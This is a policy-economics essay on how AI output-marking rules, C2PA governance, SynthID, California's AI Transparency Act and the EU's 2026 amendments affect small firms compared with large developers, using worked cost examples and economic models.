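A large company can also gain from a rule by selling other firms what they need to comply with it. A five-person start-up can meet its marking duty cheaply by building on a model whose maker already marks the output, but it then depends on a supplier it may find hard to leave. That dependence can arise even if the start-up pays no more per image for compliance than its largest competitor.

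### A start-up's choice

Suppose the start-up sells 5 million images a year and is choosing between two models that are equally good and cost the same to run. One is an open-weight model, and the start-up would have to spend an assumed €50,000 a year to add its own watermark, signed metadata and detector. The other is a large developer's model that includes all three for an extra half a cent per image, or €25,000 a year.

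Renting the marked model saves the start-up €25,000 a year. It also replaces a fixed cost with a variable one, so selling fewer images no longer raises the cost of each. The start-up's own system would be cheaper only if it sold more than 10 million images a year.

Over time, however, the start-up builds its product around the rented model. To leave, it would have to rewrite prompts, rebuild features and find a way to keep its old images detectable, since the Code of Practice requires a new detector to recognize old marks. If this costs €60,000, spread over three years, the developer can raise its price a good deal before the start-up leaves.

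| Start-up's best alternative | Yearly cost of the alternative, including switching | Most the developer can charge for marking |
|---|---|---|
| Another marked model at the original price | €45,000 | 0.9 cents per image |
| Its own marking system | €70,000 | 1.4 cents per image |

At 1.4 cents, the start-up pays €20,000 a year more than if it had built its own system from the start. Competition between suppliers limits this extra cost, and a long fixed-price contract would too.

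Market shares might not reveal this problem. The start-up could keep every customer while its supplier took most of its profit, and the HHI for image generators would stay the same. The supplier may also be a competitor. Google, for example, sells access to its image models and offers its own image generator.

A company that buys marking tools does not transfer its legal duty to the supplier. In advertising, for example, PPC Land (2026) reports that Google's tools automatically mark the images they generate, but Google's documentation leaves disclosure to the advertiser and does not guarantee that using Google's label setting satisfies the law.

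The start-up is at least unlikely to take on the separate duties for general-purpose models by adapting another developer's model. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), the EU's AI Office expects those duties to apply to very few of the companies that make such adaptations.

### What happens when one developer supplies competing firms

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model a developer that sells access to its model to two competing firms. The developer sets a price for each use and another for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a firm's own data. Each firm then decides how much data to use, which determines the quality of its product, and finally sets its own price. Demand for the first firm's product is

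d₁ = 1 − p₁ − g(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + h(q₁ − q₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices, and q₁ and q₂ are the quality of their products. g measures how readily buyers switch to the cheaper product, and h measures how readily they switch to the better one.

A government can raise h by making quality easier to compare, for example by banning fake reviews. Qian and colleagues find that this always benefits consumers and the developer but reduces the two firms' profits. Each firm pays for more fine-tuning to win customers from the other, but neither succeeds because the firms are identical. The developer can also charge more for fine-tuning. If the model's base quality is zero and its other parameters are all 1, raising h from 0.5 to 1 increases the developer's profit by about 5 percent and cuts each firm's by about 10 percent.

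This result depends on the developer having no rival, so that the two firms can't switch to another supplier or an open-weight model and have to accept its prices. The paper also studies competition policy and computing subsidies rather than marking, and a watermark doesn't tell buyers which generator is better. In the model, measures that make buyers more sensitive to price can reduce the developer's profits while raising those of the two firms.

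### Who has to meet the standard

The EU's marking duty binds the company that offers the finished system, not a developer that supplies only the model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) consider a developer that makes a model somewhat safe and a specialist firm that builds on it and makes it safer, with the two sharing the revenue. They show how a minimum standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

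The example below uses the simplest version of their model, in which the companies split revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The specialist is a start-up.

| | No rule | Start-up must ensure safety of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safety added by the start-up | 0.5 | 0.9 |
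| Safety of the final product | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Developer's profit | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Start-up's profit | 0.75 | 0.09 |

Without the rule, the developer invests in safety because a safer product earns more. Under the rule, it can invest nothing and rely on the start-up to reach 0.9. The start-up stays in business but loses almost all its profit. Laufer and colleagues also let the two companies bargain over the split in advance, and find that weak rules of this kind reduce safety in a wide range of cases. Suitable standards for both companies can leave both better off than no rule would.

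*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion using a model with one developer and several competing firms. In this model, minimum standards increase investment in safety whether they apply to the developer or to the firms. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. But Tsoy also finds that strict standards reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market, which would leave its customers looking for another supplier.

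For watermarks, the harmful effect seems less likely with the largest developers. Google and OpenAI offer their own image generators, so they have to mark the output anyway and have already paid for the technology. A developer that only supplies models has more reason to leave the watermarking to its customers.

### When a customer cannot easily leave

A start-up that depends on its supplier may also get a worse watermark. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that decides how much outsiders can inspect its system and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can penalize the vendor only if there is evidence against it.

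Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can act on what it finds. The model divides the customer's power to obtain a remedy by 1 + s, where s is the cost of switching. The customer keeps half of that power when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9. A customer that can't leave therefore monitors less, the regulator receives less evidence, and the vendor spends less on preventing harm. The vendor still meets the visible requirement but has no reason to open its system to further inspection.

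In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, 37 percent when switching costs are high, and 27 percent when they are low. Adding strong independent audits reduces the chance of harm to zero. Somewhat weaker audits would be enough even if switching costs stayed high, because audits produce evidence without the customer's help.

A start-up, for example, might stop testing whether a supplier's watermark survives cropping because it couldn't do anything about a failed test. The model's result depends on the vendor controlling much of the evidence. The model also has only one vendor and takes switching costs as given, so it can't show competitors offering easier terms to win customers.

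But outsiders can test a watermark themselves if they have the detector, which the Code of Practice requires signatories to provide for free. The problem is probably worse for high-risk systems, where a firm may depend on its supplier for information about the training data.

### Who governs C2PA

C2PA's standard for signed metadata is much more open than a single company's product. Anyone can implement it without joining the organization. The Joint Development Foundation, the legal body that hosts C2PA, sets out the terms in an earlier version of its charter. C2PA publishes its specifications under an open license and its software as open source, and members agree to license essential patents without charge. A member can exclude a patent if it gives notice before C2PA adopts the specification.

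Influence over the standard is less evenly distributed. The table below combines the fees and voting rules in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) with the joining rules from a C2PA presentation (2025).

| | Steering member | General member | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee | $35,000 | $5,000 | None |
| How to join | By invitation | By application | Open to all |
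| Working groups | Any | Any | Those the steering committee chooses |
| Part in decisions that need a supermajority | Yes | In working groups | No |
| Seat on the steering committee | Yes | No | No |

Steering and general members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs extra. The steering fee was $27,000 in the earlier agreement. For a start-up with revenue of $500,000, the current fee would be 7 percent of revenue, and the start-up would also need an invitation.

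The steering committee approves the final specifications and can adopt policies that bind every member. It tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs the votes of three-quarters of its active members. Each company has one vote, so Google can't outvote a smaller member on its own. Only steering members can appeal a decision, and only over a procedural error.

The first steering committee members were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which specializes in verifying images. By September 2024, the committee also included Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Publicis and Sony, according to C2PA (2024). TikTok, previously a general member, joined the committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026), which announced the move, identifies Clement Wolf as C2PA's chair. He is also a director in Google's trust and safety division, according to his ITIF profile, *Clement Wolf*.

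A start-up can sign its images without a vote on the committee, but the committee's decisions can still affect its costs. Before the conformance program, companies could join an interim list of trusted signers. C2PA closed that list to new entries on 1 January 2026. Companies already on it could keep signing until their certificates expired, while a start-up that arrived later had to pass the program first. Grove argues that the program closed a security gap, and he is probably right, but the change still favored companies already on the list.

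C2PA approves the companies that issue the certificates rather than issuing them itself, and a start-up can choose among those companies. SSL.com's free certificate makes this easier, but the company sets the terms. Grove's article lists 10,000 free timestamps a year, while SSL.com's sales page lists 2,500. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* adds that customers who pay for the premium service get security document templates that simplify the application.

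### SynthID and the alternatives

SynthID belongs to one company, Google, unlike C2PA's standard. Massin names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as Google's partners in promoting watermarking tools that use SynthID. The Mainstream's *Google and OpenAI expand AI content verification efforts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's part is to add SynthID to the images its models generate. Google's announcement gives no prices or terms for other companies.

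The more companies use SynthID, the more reason a platform has to look for it. According to PPC Land, YouTube automatically labels videos that carry a SynthID watermark or C2PA metadata. If the start-up develops its own watermark, YouTube may not recognize it, and the start-up's customers would then have to label their videos by hand. Some customers might prefer no automatic label, because audiences can react badly to one.

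Large platforms also affect how useful the start-up's metadata is. The Code encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata when someone uploads a file, but it doesn't require them to. A platform can therefore remove the metadata even if the start-up signed every image correctly.

Free alternatives include C2PA's open-source software, the text version of SynthID, which Google released as open source in 2024, and the watermarking tools Meta has published for audio and video. These reduce the cost of adding a mark, but getting platforms and journalists to check for it remains a problem.

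### What would make a shared detector neutral

The Code lets signatories run a detector jointly, which could solve this problem for small firms. PPC Land suggests that Google's existing partnerships could meet the requirement if they treat participants equally and accept other signatories, including small ones. But small firms must also be able to afford to join. Suppose a shared detector costs €1 million a year and has 50 members. The start-up would pay €20,000 if members split the cost equally, but €100 if they split it by number of images generated and the start-up accounted for 0.01 percent of the total.

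A neutral detector would also have to read every member's marks equally well. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of C2PA, argues that any two approved tools should agree on whether a record is valid, but finds that the security properties in C2PA's specifications do not include this. If one tool accepts a start-up's record and another rejects it, a customer may conclude that only well-known companies are safe to buy from. An independent body could test the detector and publish error rates for each member's marks.

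Members would also need to be able to leave. If the detector stopped reading the old marks of members that left, a start-up would have to stay or find another way to check years of images. The rules could require the operator to keep reading former members' marks for a reasonable fee.

Even without keeping the files, the operator could count how often people check each member's images. If it sells its own generator, it could use that count to see which rivals are growing. Members could prevent this by choosing an operator that sells no generator. They could also give small firms seats on its board without charging them $35,000.

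### Do large firms want these rules?

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Dickinson (2026) applies the idea to technology in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because a few large firms each gain a lot from a favorable rule while everyone else loses a little. If a rule brings each of ten companies €1 million and costs each of 10 million customers €1, the companies will hire lobbyists and the customers probably won't notice. Regulators may also depend on the industry for technical expertise.

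Dickinson opposes most laws written for a particular technology, and he argues from theory and history. The EU's codes don't easily fit the simplest version of regulatory capture, in which large firms ask for the rules. When Google signed the transparency code, Massin warned that more regulatory complexity could conflict with Europe's competitiveness goals. Meta refused to sign the 2025 code for general-purpose models and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet reported. A year later, Meta signed the transparency code, along with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026).

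Meta's two decisions may be consistent, since the 2025 code's chapters on copyright and safety have little to do with watermarks. Signing is also weak evidence of support for the law, because the duty to mark output applies whether or not a company signs.

Companies can also support a standard while objecting to a law that requires one. In March 2026, C2PA and ITIF held an event on Capitol Hill about how transparency could strengthen trust in digital content, according to ITIF. Google could want everyone to adopt C2PA and SynthID and still prefer that the EU not regulate how they do it.

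#### Why opposition doesn't settle the question

A company opposes a rule that would reduce its own profit, even if the rule would also harm its small rivals. Suppose a marking rule costs a large company €2 million a year and drives several small competitors out of business, and their former customers bring the large company €1 million in profit. The large company lobbies against the rule because it is €1 million worse off, even though its market share has grown.

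A company that expects a law to pass may criticize it in public to bargain for a milder version, or one that suits the tools it already has. A law may also protect one of a large company's products from competition while making a dozen others more expensive.

Support for a rule is just as hard to interpret. A company might support marking AI outputs because it expects weaker rivals to struggle to comply, or because its business suffers when people stop trusting what they see online.

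The EU's lobbying register shows roughly how much an organization spends and which laws it works on, but not what it asked for in each clause, so it doesn't show whether the organization tried to weaken a rule or turn it against competitors. No study appears to compare how often small and large firms attend or vote in C2PA's working groups, so the membership rules are the best available guide to who writes the standard.

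A better test of capture would be to examine individual provisions, such as the Code's requirements for marking in the underlying model, which the drafters softened. If the consultation responses show that large developers asked for this change and small companies opposed it, large firms may have shaped the rule in their favor even while they criticized the law as a whole.

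## Exemptions and lighter duties for small firms

Lawmakers can also favor small firms by exempting them, requiring less paperwork, lowering the maximum fine, or letting them test a product under a regulator's supervision before launch. California exempted smaller AI providers from its marking rules, then ended the exemption less than two months after the rules took effect.

### California's user threshold

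The California AI Transparency Act originally applied only to companies whose generative AI system had "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users" and was publicly accessible in the state, so a start-up with 900,000 monthly users was exempt. According to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the law, covered companies had to embed hidden provenance data in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users an optional visible label, and provide a free detection tool.

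User numbers are a poor guide to what a company can afford. A five-person start-up with a free app could pass a million visitors in a month while earning almost nothing. A large company whose only generator was a specialist tool with 50,000 users would have been exempt.

The duties began in August 2026. On 30 September, California enacted SB 1000, which removed the threshold with immediate effect. The new text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

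The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Legislators wanted to reach people who download and modify open-source systems. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, also argued that implementing provenance standards costs little compared with developing a model.

The second reason is weakest for the people described in the first, those who modify open-source models, because they didn't pay to develop the original models. If a modification costs $20,000 and marking costs $10,000 a year, marking raises the first-year cost by 50%, even if $10,000 is small compared with what the original developer spent.

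The Assembly committee recorded no opposition. TechNet, a technology trade group, asked for amendments, but the comments the committee quotes are about sales to businesses, the use of data and the policing of licensees, not the threshold. The lack of opposition is only weak evidence that small developers can manage the duties, because a two-person company is unlikely to follow a bill through the legislature.

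SB 1000 also made the duties lighter for everyone. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label, and they can send users to a third party's detection tool instead of building one, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The tool must comply with the law and read the provider's marks. The third-party option probably helps small firms most, since they have the fewest users over whom to spread the cost of a detector. The law keeps its threshold of two million monthly users for online platforms, which must start checking content for provenance data in January 2027.

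California's penalty is $5,000 per violation regardless of a firm's size, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a start-up that omits its marks for a week could owe $35,000. The EU's maximum fine for a start-up with a turnover of €1 million is €30,000, however long the breach lasts, so a very small firm now risks more by ignoring California's law.

China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, have no size threshold. They require visible or audible labels on much AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata.

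### What the EU changed in July 2026

For high-risk systems, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, gave small mid-caps several kinds of relief that SMEs already had. SMEs have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. Small mid-caps are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that small mid-caps tend to grow faster than SMEs but face similar difficulties with paperwork.

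| Relief | Before the change | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified version of some parts of the quality management system | Firms with fewer than ten employees | SMEs with no partner or linked companies |
| Lower maximum fine | SMEs | SMEs, and small mid-caps for most breaches |
| Priority access to sandboxes | SMEs, in national sandboxes | Also SMEs and small mid-caps, in any EU-level sandbox |
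| Exemption from marking or labelling | None | None |

The simplified form covers the same subjects as the full documentation in less detail, and outside assessors must accept it. Every provider can scale its quality management system to its size, but must keep the rigor its product needs to comply.

Simplifying the quality management system could save much more than simplifying the documentation. On the 2021 cost estimates by Renda and colleagues, the 50-person recruitment firm would save only 4 to 7 percent of its one-off costs if the form halved the work of documenting its product. Halving the cost of setting up its quality management system would save about a third, but the actual saving depends on guidelines that the Commission has to write.

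The simplified rules also exclude SMEs with partner or linked companies. A partner is generally a company that holds at least 25 percent of the firm, although venture capital funds can usually hold more without counting as partners. This condition stops a large company from putting its recruitment software into a small subsidiary to qualify for the simplified rules. It can also exclude a real start-up that sold a 30 percent stake to a large technology company.

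For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for most breaches fell from €15 million to €3 million. This reduction doesn't apply to AI practices that the Act bans.

Low limits on fines can also weaken a rule. If marking costs a start-up €50,000 a year and the maximum fine is €30,000, ignoring the rule costs less than obeying it, even if the start-up is certain to be caught. But the authorities can also order the start-up to fix or withdraw its product, which may worry it more than the fine.

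Another change helps small firms get information from their suppliers. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system has to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and can now be fined if it doesn't. This could help the recruitment firm more than a shorter form would, because the firm can't easily document a model it didn't build. But the firm still has to negotiate the agreement, probably with a much larger company.

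Legislators removed only two items from the registration form: the provider's summary of why its listed system isn't high-risk and the list of countries where it sells the product. The authorities can still ask for the full assessment, so providers save little work, and the main effect is to give the public less information.

### Where small firms got no relief

None of this lightens the duties that apply to most publishers, artists and image generators. The amendments changed only one paragraph of Article 50, which covers codes of practice. Every provider with a product already on sale, including Google, got the extra four months to add marks. ACT also complains that the law gave no relief from the rules on general-purpose models, and that small firms asked for more templates and practical tools but got changes to the legal text.

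The voluntary Code of Practice lets providers with fewer than one million monthly users charge heavy users of their detectors. The California law may have inspired that figure. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the leaders of the group that drafted the Code's marking rules as calling the law "instrumental" in their work.

The allowance is narrow. According to Freshfields, it applies only if the detector is expensive to run, the fee must be proportionate, and regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups keep unlimited free access. The users who can be charged are therefore mostly businesses, such as an advertising company that checks thousands of images a day. The allowance doesn't help a start-up whose tool generates a fake picture of a flooded station that goes viral, because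 a million people who each check it once are not heavy users.

### What the delay is worth

The postponement may be the largest benefit for high-risk providers, although it applies to firms of every size. Until the new deadline, a firm avoids the running costs of a compliance system it doesn't yet need. Renda and colleagues estimated these costs at €62,400 a year for a 50-person firm, so the 16-month delay for recruitment software would save such a firm about €83,000. As ACT points out, the delay doesn't make compliance cheaper once it is due.

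The delay helps unprepared firms most, and many of those are probably small. A company saves much less if it already runs a quality management system for other reasons or if it prepared for the original deadline. Even a small firm gains little if it borrowed money to be ready on time.

### Staying below the threshold

Any rule that begins at a certain size gives firms a reason to stay below that size. Economists have studied this closely in France, where many labor laws start at 50 employees. Some owners stop hiring at 49, so France has noticeably more firms just below the threshold than just above it.

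*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of the rules using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. For firms above the size threshold, the rules cost the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The loss to the whole economy was about 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

The loss arises partly because productive firms stay too small. Firms above the size threshold also hire fewer people, which lowers wages and so reduces exempt firms' labor costs. If wages can't fall, some people lose their jobs instead. In an earlier version of the paper, Garicano and colleagues found that small firms gained the most, while workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat less.

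The French rules helped small firms as a group but discouraged some of them from growing, which complicates the claim that regulation favors large firms. An AI rule with a similar threshold could protect the market leader from the few start-ups that might have become serious rivals, even while sparing hundreds of others.

The effect of California's threshold would probably have been much weaker. Suppose marking costs a start-up $50,000 a year and each monthly user brings in 60 cents of profit a year. Once the start-up passes the threshold of a million users, it needs another 83,000 to cover the cost. It therefore earns more by staying just below the threshold if it expects to level off at 1.05 million users, but has no reason to stop there if it is on its way to 5 million. Holding down visits to a public website can also be harder than not hiring a fiftieth employee.

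The EU's relief should also cause less distortion than the French rules, because a growing firm loses it in stages. At 250 employees it loses the simplified quality management system, but it keeps the simplified form and the lower fines until it outgrows the small mid-cap class. Under the EU's definition, a firm also normally loses SME status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row. The amendments moved the largest drop in relief from 250 employees to 750, where there are far fewer firms.

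### Do sandboxes help?

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, on its own or with other countries. If a sandbox opens on that date, firms will have only four months to test recruitment software and act on the results before the rules for it begin.

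The EU's AI Office can set up its own sandbox, where it must give SMEs and small mid-caps priority, but it can admit only systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The recruitment firm rents its model, so it probably can't enter this sandbox despite having priority. ACT calls sandbox access "a promise, not yet a guarantee", because the entry requirements are still unclear.

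The best-known evidence on whether sandboxes work comes from the one that the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened in 2016. It let firms try new products on a limited number of real customers. The FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applications and reported that about 90 percent of the firms that completed testing in the first round were moving toward a wider launch.

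That success rate could be due to the FCA's choice of firms. It admitted applicants only if their product was innovative, likely to benefit consumers and ready to test, and firms like that often succeed without help. In 2020, economists at the Bank for International Settlements tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from the effect of this selection. They found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, relative to firms that did not enter, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 percent.

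The economists also compared firms from earlier rounds with firms that the FCA admitted later, and the results held up. Both groups had met the FCA's standards, so a difference in quality is less likely to explain why the earlier group raised money sooner. This is good evidence that admission itself helped, though the comparison can't fully rule out that firms apply just when they are ready to look for investors.

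Whether sandboxes help small firms in general is less clear. If investors treat admission as a sign of quality, some of the extra money that admitted firms raise might otherwise have gone to start-ups that the regulator turned away. The benefit may also be smaller in AI than in finance. A financial firm often needs a license before it can trade, so early contact with the regulator removes a major uncertainty. The recruitment firm can assess its own product and start selling it without a regulator's approval.

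### The case against lighter rules

The main objection to exempting small providers is that the harm a product causes doesn't depend on the size of its provider. A generator with 20,000 users can produce a fake that millions of people see. If only large generators had to mark their output, the people the law is meant to stop would use small ones to make unmarked fakes.

The number of employees is an even worse measure of harm than the number of users. A 50-person recruitment firm might rank a million job applicants a year for a few large employers. Its small staff is a better reason to simplify its paperwork than to excuse it from testing for bias. The EU's amendments broadly take this approach, since they leave the requirements for the software itself in place.

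Relief can also fail because customers don't accept it. An outside assessor has to accept the simplified form, but an employer choosing recruitment software may demand the full documentation to protect itself. A start-up exempt from marking may have to mark its images anyway if advertising agencies refuse to buy unmarked ones. There seem to be no figures yet on how often this happens under AI rules. But Trebbi and colleagues give evidence that exemptions keep compliance work low in small American firms, which suggests that customers don't usually cancel the whole benefit.

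The Commission justified its proposals with an estimate that its wider package of changes to digital laws would save businesses €5 billion by 2029. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Berlin think tank Jacques Delors Centre, objects that this estimate counts what companies would save but not what the changes would cost them, consumers or the authorities.

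The Commission had proposed to abolish the duty to register systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. It expected this to save €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, but a single extra investigation by the authorities could use up much of the total saving. The Commission also counted savings of €222.75 million a year from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, although governments would have had to pay for some of the training instead.

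The criticism is fair, but the Centre wrote in March, before the law was final. The European Parliament and Council kept registration and weakened the training duty without abolishing it. The estimates therefore don't describe the law that passed, and correcting them would not show whether its relief for small firms is worthwhile.

The Centre also argues that looser rules may entrench large foreign technology companies, which have the lawyers to exploit any loopholes. The argument is more convincing for changes that apply to everyone, such as the delay, than for those limited by size. Google is too large to use the simplified form, but it does get the extra time. It can also more easily afford a lawyer than a small firm can to work out whether an update to an old product counts as a significant change that would bring it under the new rules.
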